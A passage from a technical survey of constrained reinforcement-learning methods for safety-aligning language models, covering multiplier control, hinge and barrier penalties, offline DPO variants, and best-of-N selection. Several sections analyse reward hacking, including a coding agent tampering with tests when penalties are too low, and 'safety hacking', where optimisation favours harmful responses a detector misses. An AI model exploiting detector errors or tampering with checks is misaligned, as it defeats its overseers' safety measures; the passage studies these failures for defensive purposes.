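$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max(0,\, C_k - C_{k-1})\big)$$

Here Δₖ = Cₖ − d is the current violation, and Iₖ is the running total of violations, which cannot go below zero. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is essentially the ordinary update with η = K_I.

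The proportional term reacts immediately to the current violation and vanishes once the cost meets the limit. In the two-response example, it damps λ as if β were larger by vK_P. With K_P = 1, this effective β rises from 0.1 to 0.26, and the η at which λ starts to overshoot rises from 0.0025 to 0.017. A stronger KL penalty would also add damping, but it would hold the policy closer to the starting model. The proportional term doesn't change the final policy, because the violation is zero at that point.

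The derivative term responds to rising costs, so λ can increase before the policy reaches the limit. It does not respond to falling costs, so it never slows an improvement. Stooke and colleagues smooth the term because it depends on the difference between two noisy estimates. They also warn that derivative control can itself cause instability.

They tested the controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach a goal and incur a cost for touching hazards on the way. The ordinary update overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. For a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 50, increasing K_I shrank the swings until they disappeared, but it also reduced the reward. With K_I = 0.1 in a related task, λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, so the robot had little chance to learn its task. A moderate K_I with a proportional term removed most of the swings and kept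 the reward high. Adding the derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit.

Their main safety measure is the total number of violations during training. That suits a robot that can damage itself while it learns. The final policy matters more for a language model that nobody uses until training ends, although a steadier run also makes that policy more predictable.

Overshoot could also make the detector less reliable. If rewording a response lowers its cost score by 0.1 without making it safer, the policy gains 0.6 points of reward at λ = 6 and 2 points at λ = 20. A spike in λ therefore increases the reward for exploiting the detector's errors, even when the policy already meets the limit.

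The integral term can grow too large when the starting policy is very unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the running total with a weighted average, which can't grow without bound. But the average returns to zero when the violations do, and then nothing keeps λ at the positive value it needs. The cost therefore settles above the limit, by 0.06 if λ* is 6 and K_P + K_I is 100. A designer who uses the average has to set the limit lower to compensate.

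Some regularised methods also leave a residual constraint violation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that add a quadratic penalty on λ and whose last iterate provably converges. If that penalty is (ε/2)λ², λ settles where the violation equals ελ, which is again 0.06 for ε = 0.01 and λ = 6. The paper's own method solves for λ directly on a fixed batch of data and leaves PPO's policy update unchanged.

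### Optimistic updates

ReLOAD changes both the policy update and the multiplier update. Instead of the current gradient, each uses an *optimistic* gradient, which is twice the current gradient minus the previous one:

$$\tilde g_k = 2g_k - g_{k-1} = g_k + (g_k - g_{k-1})$$

The term in brackets is the latest change in the gradient, used as a forecast of the next change. If the cost is falling, the forecast makes λ rise less or start falling sooner.

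Applied to λ alone, the rule adds η(Cₖ − d) + η(Cₖ − Cₖ₋₁) to λ at each update. While λ stays above zero, this is a PID controller with K_P = K_I = η and no derivative term. In the two-response example, the new term adds ηv to the effective β, which exactly cancels the ηv that the one-step delay subtracts. Without a KL penalty, the swings then neither grow nor shrink noticeably. This agrees with Moskovitz and colleagues' proof that, for some problems, the last iterate never converges when only one side uses optimism. Correcting both sides makes it converge. With a KL penalty, or with K_P much larger than K_I, correcting λ alone can be enough.

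The proof for ReLOAD covers the convex, occupancy-measure form of the problem but not neural networks. With networks, successive gradients come from different batches, so their difference is mostly noise. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates it and the current one on the same data. Reusing the last batch's gradient worked almost as well in the two-state problem but much worse in larger ones.

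Moskovitz and colleagues chose five control tasks in which ordinary methods oscillate and ran each method with eight random seeds. They scored the final policies by reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. ReLOAD scored higher than PID control, the ordinary update, and a multiplier fixed at the average value the ordinary update had learned. With ReLOAD, for example, the walking robot learned to walk on its knees, which kept it under the height limit while it moved forward.

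The gains may be smaller on other tasks, since these were chosen because they cause oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested ReLOAD on a standard suite, where they found the limits were extreme enough to avoid oscillation. ReLOAD mostly matched the other methods there and did better only where the constraint was hardest to meet.

### A last-iterate guarantee for language models

Li and colleagues brought optimistic updates to language-model training. Their method makes a trial update of both the policy and λ, then uses the trial values to compute the real update. They prove that the last policy approaches the optimum at a geometric rate, so the bound on the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed factor with each update.

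The proof assumes that the scores are bounded, that some policy meets every constraint by some margin, and that the starting model gives every possible response a probability of at least p_min. It also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. For a neural network, Li and colleagues need further assumptions about how smoothly the network's behaviour depends on its weights and how accurate each update is. The last policy then reaches only a neighbourhood of the best policy the network can represent.

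The size of that neighbourhood depends partly on p_min, which is tiny for text. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and most possible responses are far less likely. The guarantee may therefore be too loose to be informative about an actual chat model.

They illustrate the method with a two-response problem in which the better response may have a probability of at most 0.3, β is 0.05, and both step sizes are 0.6. The ordinary updates failed to converge, while the optimistic ones settled at the optimum. The formula for delay predicts this failure. Since v is 0.21, a one-step delay makes swings grow if η is above 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24, and here it is 0.6. By the same formula, ordinary updates would also converge near the optimum, though slowly, if training measured the new policy's cost before changing λ. In this problem, then,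 a larger η needs a correction for delay, which could be optimism or a different order of updates.

Li and colleagues then trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with the released Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They used large steps (η = 0.5) to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended less safe. In the final evaluation, the optimistic version scored better on both helpfulness and safety.

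This is useful evidence that the correction allows larger steps, but it is a narrow test of the theory. Li and colleagues corrected only the update of log λ and used ordinary PPO for the policy. They compared this with an ordinary run at the same large steps, but a smaller η or a PID controller might have done as well. The scores also came from learned reward and cost models, which may share the flaws of the similar models used in training.

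### Keeping the multiplier within bounds

A very large λ is a problem even when it is steady. At λ = 99, the penalised reward R − λC can produce gradients a hundred times as large as usual, and one update may ruin the policy. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ, which makes it a weighted average of the reward and cost gradients.

Safe RLHF uses the same division but leaves the KL penalty outside it, which affects stability. In the two-response example with α = 1 and β = 0.1, leaving the KL penalty undivided raises the η at which λ starts to overshoot from 0.0025 to about 0.024. Dividing the KL penalty as well lowers this threshold to about 0.0004, because the division slows the policy but not λ.

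Moskovitz and colleagues achieve much the same thing with a sigmoid function. With one constraint, they learn an unrestricted number μ, then weight the constraint score by σ(μ) and the task reward by 1 − σ(μ). Both weights stay between 0 and 1, but their ratio is e^μ, so the constraint can still dominate if necessary. For equality constraints, where the weight may need to be negative, they use tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1.

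A hard cap on λ is riskier, because a cap below λ* makes the limit unenforceable. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* sets the cap at twice an upper bound on λ*. The bound can be computed from any policy known to be safe, by dividing the quality it gives up compared with the optimum by its margin below the limit.

In the two-response example without a KL penalty, always choosing A gives up 1.2 points of quality and stays 0.2 below the limit, so the bound is 6 and the cap is 12. For a real model, nobody knows the optimal quality, and the paper tunes the cap by experiment.

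These methods all stabilize a single multiplier, but setting a separate limit for each prompt would require many multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a framework for stably learning a separate multiplier for each state. An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared violation to the objective, which damps oscillations much as a proportional term does.

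### Penalties that start before the limit

The ordinary update raises λ only after the cost has exceeded the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace the running multiplier with a *barrier*, a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit. Let g = C − d be the violation, which is negative while the policy is safe. The penalty is

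$$\phi(g) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g \le -\dfrac{1}{\tau^2} \\[2ex] \tau g + \text{constant} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this formula, τ sets the steepness of the barrier, not a delay. The slope of φ plays the role of λ. It equals 1/(τ × margin) while the policy is safely below the limit, and stops rising once it reaches τ. A plain logarithm would become infinitely steep at the limit, which would make training unstable.

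In the two-response example without a KL penalty, the policy settles where the barrier's slope equals 6, the quality gained per unit of cost. With τ = 10, its average cost is 0.017 below the limit, and it chooses B 18.3% of the time. Average quality is 5.1, compared with 5.2 at the true optimum. Yang and colleagues prove that the barrier reduces the objective by at most 1/τ per constraint, which is 0.1 here and equals the actual loss.

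With τ = 5, though, the slope never exceeds 5. Choosing B then always improves the objective, so the policy chooses it regardless of the limit. So τ has to be larger than λ*, and the designer again needs a rough idea of λ* before training. A large τ also leaves a narrow margin that is hard to measure. At τ = 10, the margin of 0.017 is only half the standard error of a cost estimate from 128 responses, so the slope would fluctuate from batch to batch.

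The full method, PCPO, also rewards the policy for exploring near the limit. Yang and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with speed limits, using six random seeds. The baseline in the table adjusts a multiplier in the usual way.

| Robot (cost limit) | Baseline return | Baseline cost | PCPO return | PCPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,307 | 259 | 1,342 | 239 |
| Walker (333) | 2,785 | 295 | 3,572 | 313 |
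| Ant (465) | 3,444 | 467 | 3,752 | 449 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,303 | 515 | 3,747 | 432 |

PCPO met the limit on all four tasks, while the baseline met it only on Walker. The barrier alone may not explain this, because an older barrier method in the same experiment exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks. The comparison did not include a PID controller, which would have been a more demanding baseline. The limits were fairly loose, set at half the cost of an unconstrained robot.

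### Automatic updates against the best fixed weight

Researchers who propose a new update usually test it on tasks where the old one performs poorly. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a broader comparison on eight standard robot tasks. They trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each, and plotted reward against cost. They used these curves to pick the best fixed λ for each of two cost limits per task. They then trained with the ordinary automatic update and with a PID controller at the same limits. The study took 2,480 runs.

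The best λ varied widely between tasks and between limits on the same task. The slope of the reward–cost curve shows how much reward a slightly looser limit would add, and it often changed along the curve. In one navigation task, tightening the limit below about 20 reduced reward a lot, while loosening it above 20 added little. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing any method at several limits, since a single limit may fall on a part of the curve that favors that method.

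Their results cover 16 combinations of task and limit. A method counts as meeting the limit if its average cost over the ten seeds was within it.

| Method | Met the limit | Highest reward among methods that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed λ | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Ordinary automatic update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID controller | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining case, no method met the limit of 25, though two exceeded it by only about half a unit of cost. So the automatic updates did at least as well as a fixed weight that took 250 runs per task to find. Some of the fixed weight's misses occurred because Spoor and colleagues read the weight off a smoothed curve. On one task with a limit of 25, the weight they chose gave a cost of only 4.75.

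The middling result for PID control is weak evidence of how a well-tuned controller would perform. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. With equal coefficients, the controller is the same as the one-sided optimistic update, which has little damping of its own. Stooke and colleagues set K_P to 100 times K_I in one of the examples where they eliminated the oscillations. The ordinary update's listed step size was also much larger, at 0.035, so it could react faster.

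Results also varied widely between seeds. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, runs with the ordinary update had an average cost of 315 and a standard deviation of 191. If the costs were normally distributed, about a third of the runs would exceed the limit. Each run's cost was averaged over the last 5% of training, which can hide a rise in cost at the very end. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training under a stricter limit than the one that matters. The spread between seeds gives a rough idea of how much stricter it should be, but a developer who deploys a single policy still has to measure that policy's cost.

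## Fixed penalties and methods without a running multiplier

Spoor and colleagues searched for good fixed penalties using 250 runs per task. When the reward is pass or fail, a designer can estimate the penalty from a few measured rates.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a shortcut always passes and earns R, honest work succeeds with probability s, and each flagged response loses λ. The detector flags shortcuts at its recall and honest work at its false positive rate. On average, a shortcut then scores R − λ × recall, and honest work scores sR − λ × false positive rate. Honest work scores higher when

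$$\lambda > \frac{R\,(1-s)}{\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

The table gives this break-even penalty for R = 1 and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Recall | Unsolvable problem (s = 0) | Hard problem (s = 0.2) | Easy problem (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 2.22 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 20.0 | 16.0 | 4.00 |
| 5% | None | None | None |

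In the bottom row, the detector flags honest work as often as shortcuts, so no penalty, whatever its size, discourages shortcuts. If recall drops below the false positive rate, a larger penalty makes shortcuts more attractive.

In the first coding-agent example, one honest attempt in five succeeded and the detector was perfect, so the formula gives a break-even penalty of 0.8. That is why λ = 0.5 reinforced tampering and λ = 2 discouraged it.

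A penalty can also be too large. If the agent can give up without ever being flagged, giving up scores zero, and honest work beats it only when λ is below sR divided by the false positive rate. That ceiling is 4 for the hard problem. Some penalty satisfies both conditions only if

$$\text{recall} \times s > \text{false positive rate}$$

For the hard problem, recall must therefore exceed 25%. If honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, even perfect recall isn't enough.

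Very large penalties cause another problem in GRPO, which divides scores by the group's standard deviation. In the first example, an honest success scored +1.9 and an honest failure +0.4 at λ = 2, but at λ = 20 the scores are +0.86 and +0.75. As long as groups still contain flagged attempts, a penalty this large teaches the policy to avoid tampering but very little about solving the problem.

### Charging only above the limit

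The break-even penalty aims to make every shortcut unprofitable. To hold the average cost at a limit d, a designer can use a *hinge*, which charges only for the excess:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C] - d\big)$$

In the two-response example, B adds 6 points of quality, costs 1, and may make up at most 20% of responses. Without a KL penalty, the two kinds of penalty give these results:

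| λ | Use of B with an ordinary penalty | Use of B with a hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | Anything from 0% to 100% | Anything from 20% to 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 20% |
| 20 | 0% | 20% |

Every hinge weight above 6 makes the right policy the unique optimum, which no ordinary penalty does. In optimisation theory, such a hinge is called an *exact penalty*. This result follows from the strong duality that Huang and colleagues use. At the optimal multiplier λ*, no policy has a higher Lagrangian than the best policy within the limit. A hinge with a weight above λ* penalises exceeding the limit more than the Lagrangian does and does not reward staying below it, so no policy that exceeds the limit can score higher than the best one within it. The same argument holds with a KL penalty in the objective.

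The hinge has to apply to the average cost across responses. If each response has a cost of 0 or 1 and the hinge applies to each one separately, every flagged response gets a penalty of λ(1 − d), which is an ordinary fixed penalty.

Training estimates the average from each batch, and the penalty switches on when that estimate exceeds d. At λ = 20, the policy settles where the penalty is on for about 30% of updates, which gives an average weight of 6. With batches of 128 responses, this happens at about 18% B. At λ = 7, the penalty has to be on for 86% of updates to give the same average weight, so the policy settles at about 24% B, above the limit. Noise in the estimates therefore keeps the exact penalty from holding the policy exactly at the limit, and a weight of about twice λ* would keep it closest.

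### What Certifiable Safe RLHF certifies

Certifiable Safe RLHF, by Pandit and colleagues, uses a hinge penalty with a fixed weight of 20. It keeps Safe RLHF's reward model and PPO training but replaces the cost model with the team's own classifier, which scores responses from 0 to 1. A full training cycle took 232 to 240 A100 GPU-hours.

Their theorem is that if the absolute value of the reward never exceeds R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under the hinge penalty exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative reward. Replacing R_max with the full range of the reward makes this assumption unnecessary.

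At λ = 20, the bound is loose. If rewards go up to 10, ε is 0.5, half the cost scale. The training settings clip scores at 50, and with rewards that large ε would be 2.5, more than the maximum cost. The exact-penalty argument gives a stronger result, with no excess, but only if λ is above λ*, which the paper doesn't establish.

Even a tight bound would cover only the average score from the cost model. In a test on 1,000 prompts, the cost model classified 898 of the trained policy's responses as safe, and human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. The theorem would still hold if the cost model missed every harm, so "certifiable" safety doesn't cover actual harm. Pandit and colleagues also note that the constraint holds on average, not for each response.

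The policy may not have been trained with a working hinge. The published settings list limits of −0.4 and −0.5, but the cost can't be negative. If these values are right, the average cost always exceeds the limit, so the hinge never switches off and the method is an ordinary penalty with λ = 20. The minus signs may be a mistake, but another result also suggests the hinge wasn't working. Raising λ to 30 made all responses safe according to the cost model and greatly reduced helpfulness, whereas an exact hinge would have the same best policy at both values.

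The safety results are strong all the same. Pandit and colleagues tested the classifier and the hinge separately and together on JailbreakBench:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, people | Safe and helpful, people | Safe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
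| New classifier | Hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The fixed penalty improved safety with both cost models, and more with the new one, but the comparison may also have changed the penalty's size. In a separate test where λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. A run with an ordinary penalty of 20 would show whether the hinge itself matters.

The advantage was much smaller against other baselines. On 1,172 of the project's own prompts, people preferred the new method for harmlessness in 59% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, counting ties as half. The figure was 52% against SACPO and 51% against its variant P-SACPO, both offline methods that train on a fixed set of preference pairs without reinforcement learning.

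### Solving for the multiplier before training

Most offline methods build on DPO. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty can be turned around to recover the score from the policy:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so DPO adjusts the policy's probabilities to fit people's preferences between responses. A constraint complicates this because people label helpfulness and harm separately, not by the combined score R − λC.

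Huang and colleagues find λ* first, which allows them to create the missing labels. The dual function for a limit d is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\,(C(x,y) - d)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right]$$

Both averages use the starting model's responses, so finding the λ that minimises D requires no policy training. The researchers scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. They then labelled pairs using R − λ*C and trained the policy once with DPO.

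The same samples were reused for eight safety targets. The predicted improvements closely matched those of the trained policies, although the same cost model scored both. With GPT-4-turbo as an outside judge, the method also achieved a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than the other methods tested.

About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate, but with fewer than 100 responses per prompt the estimated multiplier was too high, especially for strict limits. For instance, if the starting model in the two-response example produces A and B equally often and β = 1, the true multiplier is 7.39. With two samples per prompt, a quarter of prompts have only B, so no multiplier can bring the estimated cost down to 0.2. With three samples, the estimated multiplier is about 8.4.

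The theoretical guarantee allows for an imperfect safety model. The trained policy's true safety falls short of the target by an amount that grows with the safety model's error on the starting model's responses. This measure of error barely reflects mistakes on kinds of response that the starting model rarely writes. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* also objects that the guarantee requires the truly optimal policy to meet the constraint under the imperfect safety model, which is hard to verify.

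A second version of the method trains one policy for helpfulness and another for safety, then uses their probabilities as scores in place of reward and cost models. It performed slightly worse, mainly because these scores were inaccurate.

### Updating the multiplier between offline runs

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* works with human labels directly. It first trains a policy π_R on the helpfulness pairs with standard DPO. For a given λ, it then trains the final policy π on the harm pairs, with this formula for the chance that people judge y₁ more harmful than y₂:

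$$\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_R(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_R(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The final policy fits the labels by making the more harmful response less likely than it is under π_R. If λ doubles, the policy has to move its log-probabilities twice as far from π_R's to fit the same labels.

After each round of training, the method estimates the policy's average cost, updates λ and trains again. It still adjusts a multiplier, but over a series of offline runs. Unlike SACPO, it doesn't require λ* in advance. It assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

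In the paper's experiments, the method outperformed SACPO and SafeDPO and performed about as well as P-SACPO, which has no theoretical guarantee. The similar results suggest that the repeated multiplier updates added little on these datasets.

### Removing unsafe responses from the preferences

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues gave up on, under which no response may have a cost above zero. Giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity enforces it, since the best policy then never writes one. This also settles how to treat each preference pair:

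| Response preferred for helpfulness | Other response | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keep the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Reverse the pair |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard the pair |

Standard DPO then trains a single model on the resulting pairs, without a reward model, cost model or multiplier. The proof assumes that the starting model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt.

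Kim and colleagues add a safety margin Δ that applies when one response is safe and the other unsafe. At β = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities must shift by a further factor of about 22,000 to reach the same loss. They prove that the margin doesn't change the best policy, while *BSO* (2026) calls it a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. Both points are correct. The best policy gives unsafe responses zero probability with or without the margin, but training stops before reaching zero, and Δ affects how close it gets.

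Kim and colleagues trained and tested SafeDPO on about 30,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project, using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. According to Paper Notes' summary, *SafeDPO*, 96.87% of responses were harmless and training was 25 times faster than Safe RLHF. On their conference poster, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the strict safety made the models more conservative. The comparison in *Every Sample Counts* was less favourable to SafeDPO.

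The strict constraint also applies only to what annotators label unsafe. If they label a harmful response safe and judge it more helpful than the other response, SafeDPO trains the policy towards it. The policy's behaviour on kinds of harm missing from the data depends on how well it generalises.

### Moving the trade-off to sampling time

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, uses the same dual function to find λ from a set of calibration prompts. For each request, the unchanged model generates several responses, and the system returns the one with the highest R − λC.

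The calibration used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To allow for prompts unlike these, the researchers recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile. They then applied different limits to Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of 20 responses:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
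| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The policy met every feasible limit. The multiplier rose tenfold between the limits of −4.25 and −4.50 because hardly any of the model's own responses had lower costs.

The theory describes a policy that samples responses with probabilities that depend on their scores, so always choosing the best of 20 only approximates it. Methods that apply R − λC to each token as the model writes have even weaker support. Most of those tested also made the model less helpful than its starting version.

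Selection with the calibrated λ gave the best trade-off of any sampling-time method when scored by the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, though Safe RLHF did better. However, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the selected responses hardly changed between λ = 0, the calibrated 0.6 and 2.0. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini not separating helpfulness from harmlessness well, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the project's models. But GPT-4o-mini gave one of the token-level methods higher harmlessness ratings as λ rose, so part of the improvement in cost scores may come from wording that affects only the cost model's scores.

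Pandit and colleagues tried a similar selection with their hinge penalty, choosing from 10 responses to each of 80 prompts. A human expert judged the selected responses safe for 76 prompts, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF. Each system used its own policy, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of selection alone.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Compute | What the designer tunes | Control over the limit |
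|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fixed penalty | One reinforcement-learning run per penalty tried | λ | Indirect, and cost can jump near λ* |
| Hinge | One reinforcement-learning run if λ is large enough | λ and d | Average cost, shifted by batch noise |
| Adjustable multiplier | One reinforcement-learning run | Step sizes and d | Average cost, with possible oscillation |
| One-shot dualisation | Scoring many samples, then one DPO run | β and d | Average cost, with a new DPO run for each limit |
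| Primal-dual DPO | One DPO run, plus another for each update of λ | Step size, cap on λ and d | Average cost |
| SafeDPO | One DPO run | Δ | No adjustable limit |
| LARA | No policy training, but 20 responses per request | Number of responses and d | Adjustable at any time, within what the model can write |

SafeDPO needs neither a reward model nor a cost model, and primal-dual DPO needs no reward model. The other methods, except the second version of one-shot dualisation, need both a quality proxy and a safety detector before they can start.

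Solving for λ first is attractive for a chat model that already writes many safe responses, because the samples take little compute to generate and can be reused. A designer could also use the resulting estimate to set a hinge weight or the starting value of an adjustable multiplier. Safe RLHF's comparison with seven fixed weights is not evidence against this approach, because none of those weights came from such an estimate.

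An adjustable multiplier is most useful when training will change the policy so much that early samples are a poor guide to the penalty needed later. At 90% recall, a coding agent that solves 20% of its problems honestly needs a penalty of at least 0.94. Once it solves 80% honestly, a penalty of 0.24 is enough, and the lower penalty reduces the loss from false alarms. Separate multipliers can also help when harms differ. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying a single safety score uniformly can make a model look safe on average while leaving it relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. Its method adjusts a separate safety margin for each category.

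Adjusting λ makes cheating harder to deter when the detector's recall falls. Suppose the hard-problem agent cheats in 10% of attempts, the false positive rate is 5%, and the limit on flags is 10%. At 90% recall, the detector flags 13.5% of attempts, so λ rises. At 30% recall, it flags only 7.5%, so λ falls, even though the break-even penalty has risen from 0.94 to 3.2. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum λ based on the lowest recall that seems plausible during training.

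## When optimising quality undermines the safety constraint

A minimum λ helps when the detector catches some of the cheating, but harm that the detector always misses receives no penalty at any λ. If that harm also scores well on quality, training makes it more common, and a heavier penalty on harm the detector catches makes it more common still.

### Why a larger penalty can't repair a miss

Suppose that 90% of the starting model's responses are safe, 9% are harmful in a way the detector flags, and 1% are harmful in a way it misses. Each flagged response has a cost of 1. Harmful responses score 3 points higher on the quality proxy than safe ones, as a full answer to a dangerous question might score above a refusal.

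If safe responses have R = 0, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the three groups these weights:

$$\text{safe: } 0.90 \qquad \text{detected harm: } 0.09\,e^{(3-\lambda)/\beta} \qquad \text{missed harm: } 0.01\,e^{3/\beta}$$

A group's share of the output is its weight divided by the sum of all three groups' weights. At β = 1 and λ = 0, the weights are 0.90, 1.81 and 0.20. Missed harm has the weight of 0.20, so it makes up 6.9% of the output. An unlimited penalty removes the group with weight 1.81, which raises missed harm's share to 18.2% even though its weight stays the same.

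| β | λ | Safe | Detected harm | Missed harm | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.9% | 62.2% | 6.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 3 | 75.6% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 31% |
| 1 | 6 | 81.4% | 0.4% | 18.2% | 2% |
| 1 | Unlimited | 81.8% | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.2% | 88.0% | 9.8% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17.9% | 1.8% | 80.3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | Unlimited | 18.2% | 0% | 81.8% | 0% |

The penalty still reduces total harm, from 69% to 18% at β = 1. But λ doesn't affect the ratio of missed harm to safe responses, which is 0.01e^(3/β) to 0.90. The penalty moves probability from detected harm to these two groups in that ratio. Safe responses get most of it at β = 1, but at β = 0.5 missed harm gets more than four times as much as safe responses.

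Recall falls in the table even though the detector never changes, because the policy stops producing the harm that the detector can catch. At β = 1 and λ = 3, a designer who still assumed 90% recall would infer a harm rate of 8.4% from the 7.6% flag rate, but the true rate is 24%. An adjustable multiplier has the same problem. With β = 0.5 and a limit of 2%, it would settle near λ = 2.9 and meet the limit even though about four in five responses would be harmful.

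The result requires errors in both the detector and the quality proxy. Discarding the starting model's flagged responses leaves 1 missed harmful response for every 90 safe ones, or 1.1%. If harmful responses had no advantage in proxy quality, an unlimited penalty would also give 1.1%, whatever the value of β. Because the proxy scores them higher, optimisation makes the missed harmful responses a larger share of the output.

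### Safety hacking in best-of-N selection

Optimising quality can undermine the safety constraint even without training. In best-of-N selection, an unchanged model writes N responses to a prompt, a detector discards those it classifies as unsafe, and the system returns the remaining response with the highest quality score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines *safety hacking* as returning a response that passes the learned safety test but violates the true safety criterion. Returning nothing because every response failed the test does not count as safety hacking.

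Their analysis compares the top scorers among the accepted responses. For any score t, let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, accepted and scores above t. Let b be the chance that it is harmful, accepted and scores above t. The system must return a harmful response if the N draws include at least one harmful response above t and no safe one. Therefore

$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \;\ge\; (1-a)^N - (1-a-b)^N$$

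Swapping the roles of safe and harmful responses gives an upper bound:

$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \;\le\; 1 - (1-b)^N + (1-a-b)^N$$

In the three-group example, no safe response scores above zero, so a = 0 and b = 0.01 at t = 0. The lower bound is then 1 − 0.99^N, which is 18% for 20 draws, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Twenty draws carry the same risk as training at β = 1 with an unlimited penalty, and about 170 draws carry the same risk as training at β = 0.5.

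Safety hacking becomes certain as N grows if there are rising thresholds $t_N$ for which

$$N\,a(t_N) \to 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad N\,b(t_N) \to \infty$$

The expected number of safe responses above the threshold approaches zero, while the expected number of harmful ones grows without limit. Good average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because only the top of the ranking matters. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which a fraction ε of responses are missed harms and the typical errors of both the detector and the reward model shrink in proportion to √ε. About 3/ε draws still give a 95% chance of safety hacking, or about 30,000 draws if one response in 10,000 is a missed harm.

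Optimisation can select harmful responses even when their average score is lower. In a simulation, safe responses that the detector accepted had a true quality of 0.8 and made up 39% of draws, while harmful responses that it missed had a true quality of 0.2 and made up 1%. The detector rejected the rest. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the accepted safe responses and 1.0 on the missed harmful ones. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192, because the largest errors were all on harmful responses. When the errors had the same standard deviation in both groups, the rate fell to zero by 32 draws.

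### One detector, two reward models

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, rejected those it classified as unsafe, and a reward model ranked the rest. A separate classifier from HarmBench provided the ground-truth labels for which responses were harmful.

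| Reward model | Harmful, 1 draw | Harmful, 256 draws | No safe response accepted | Harmful response outranked safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

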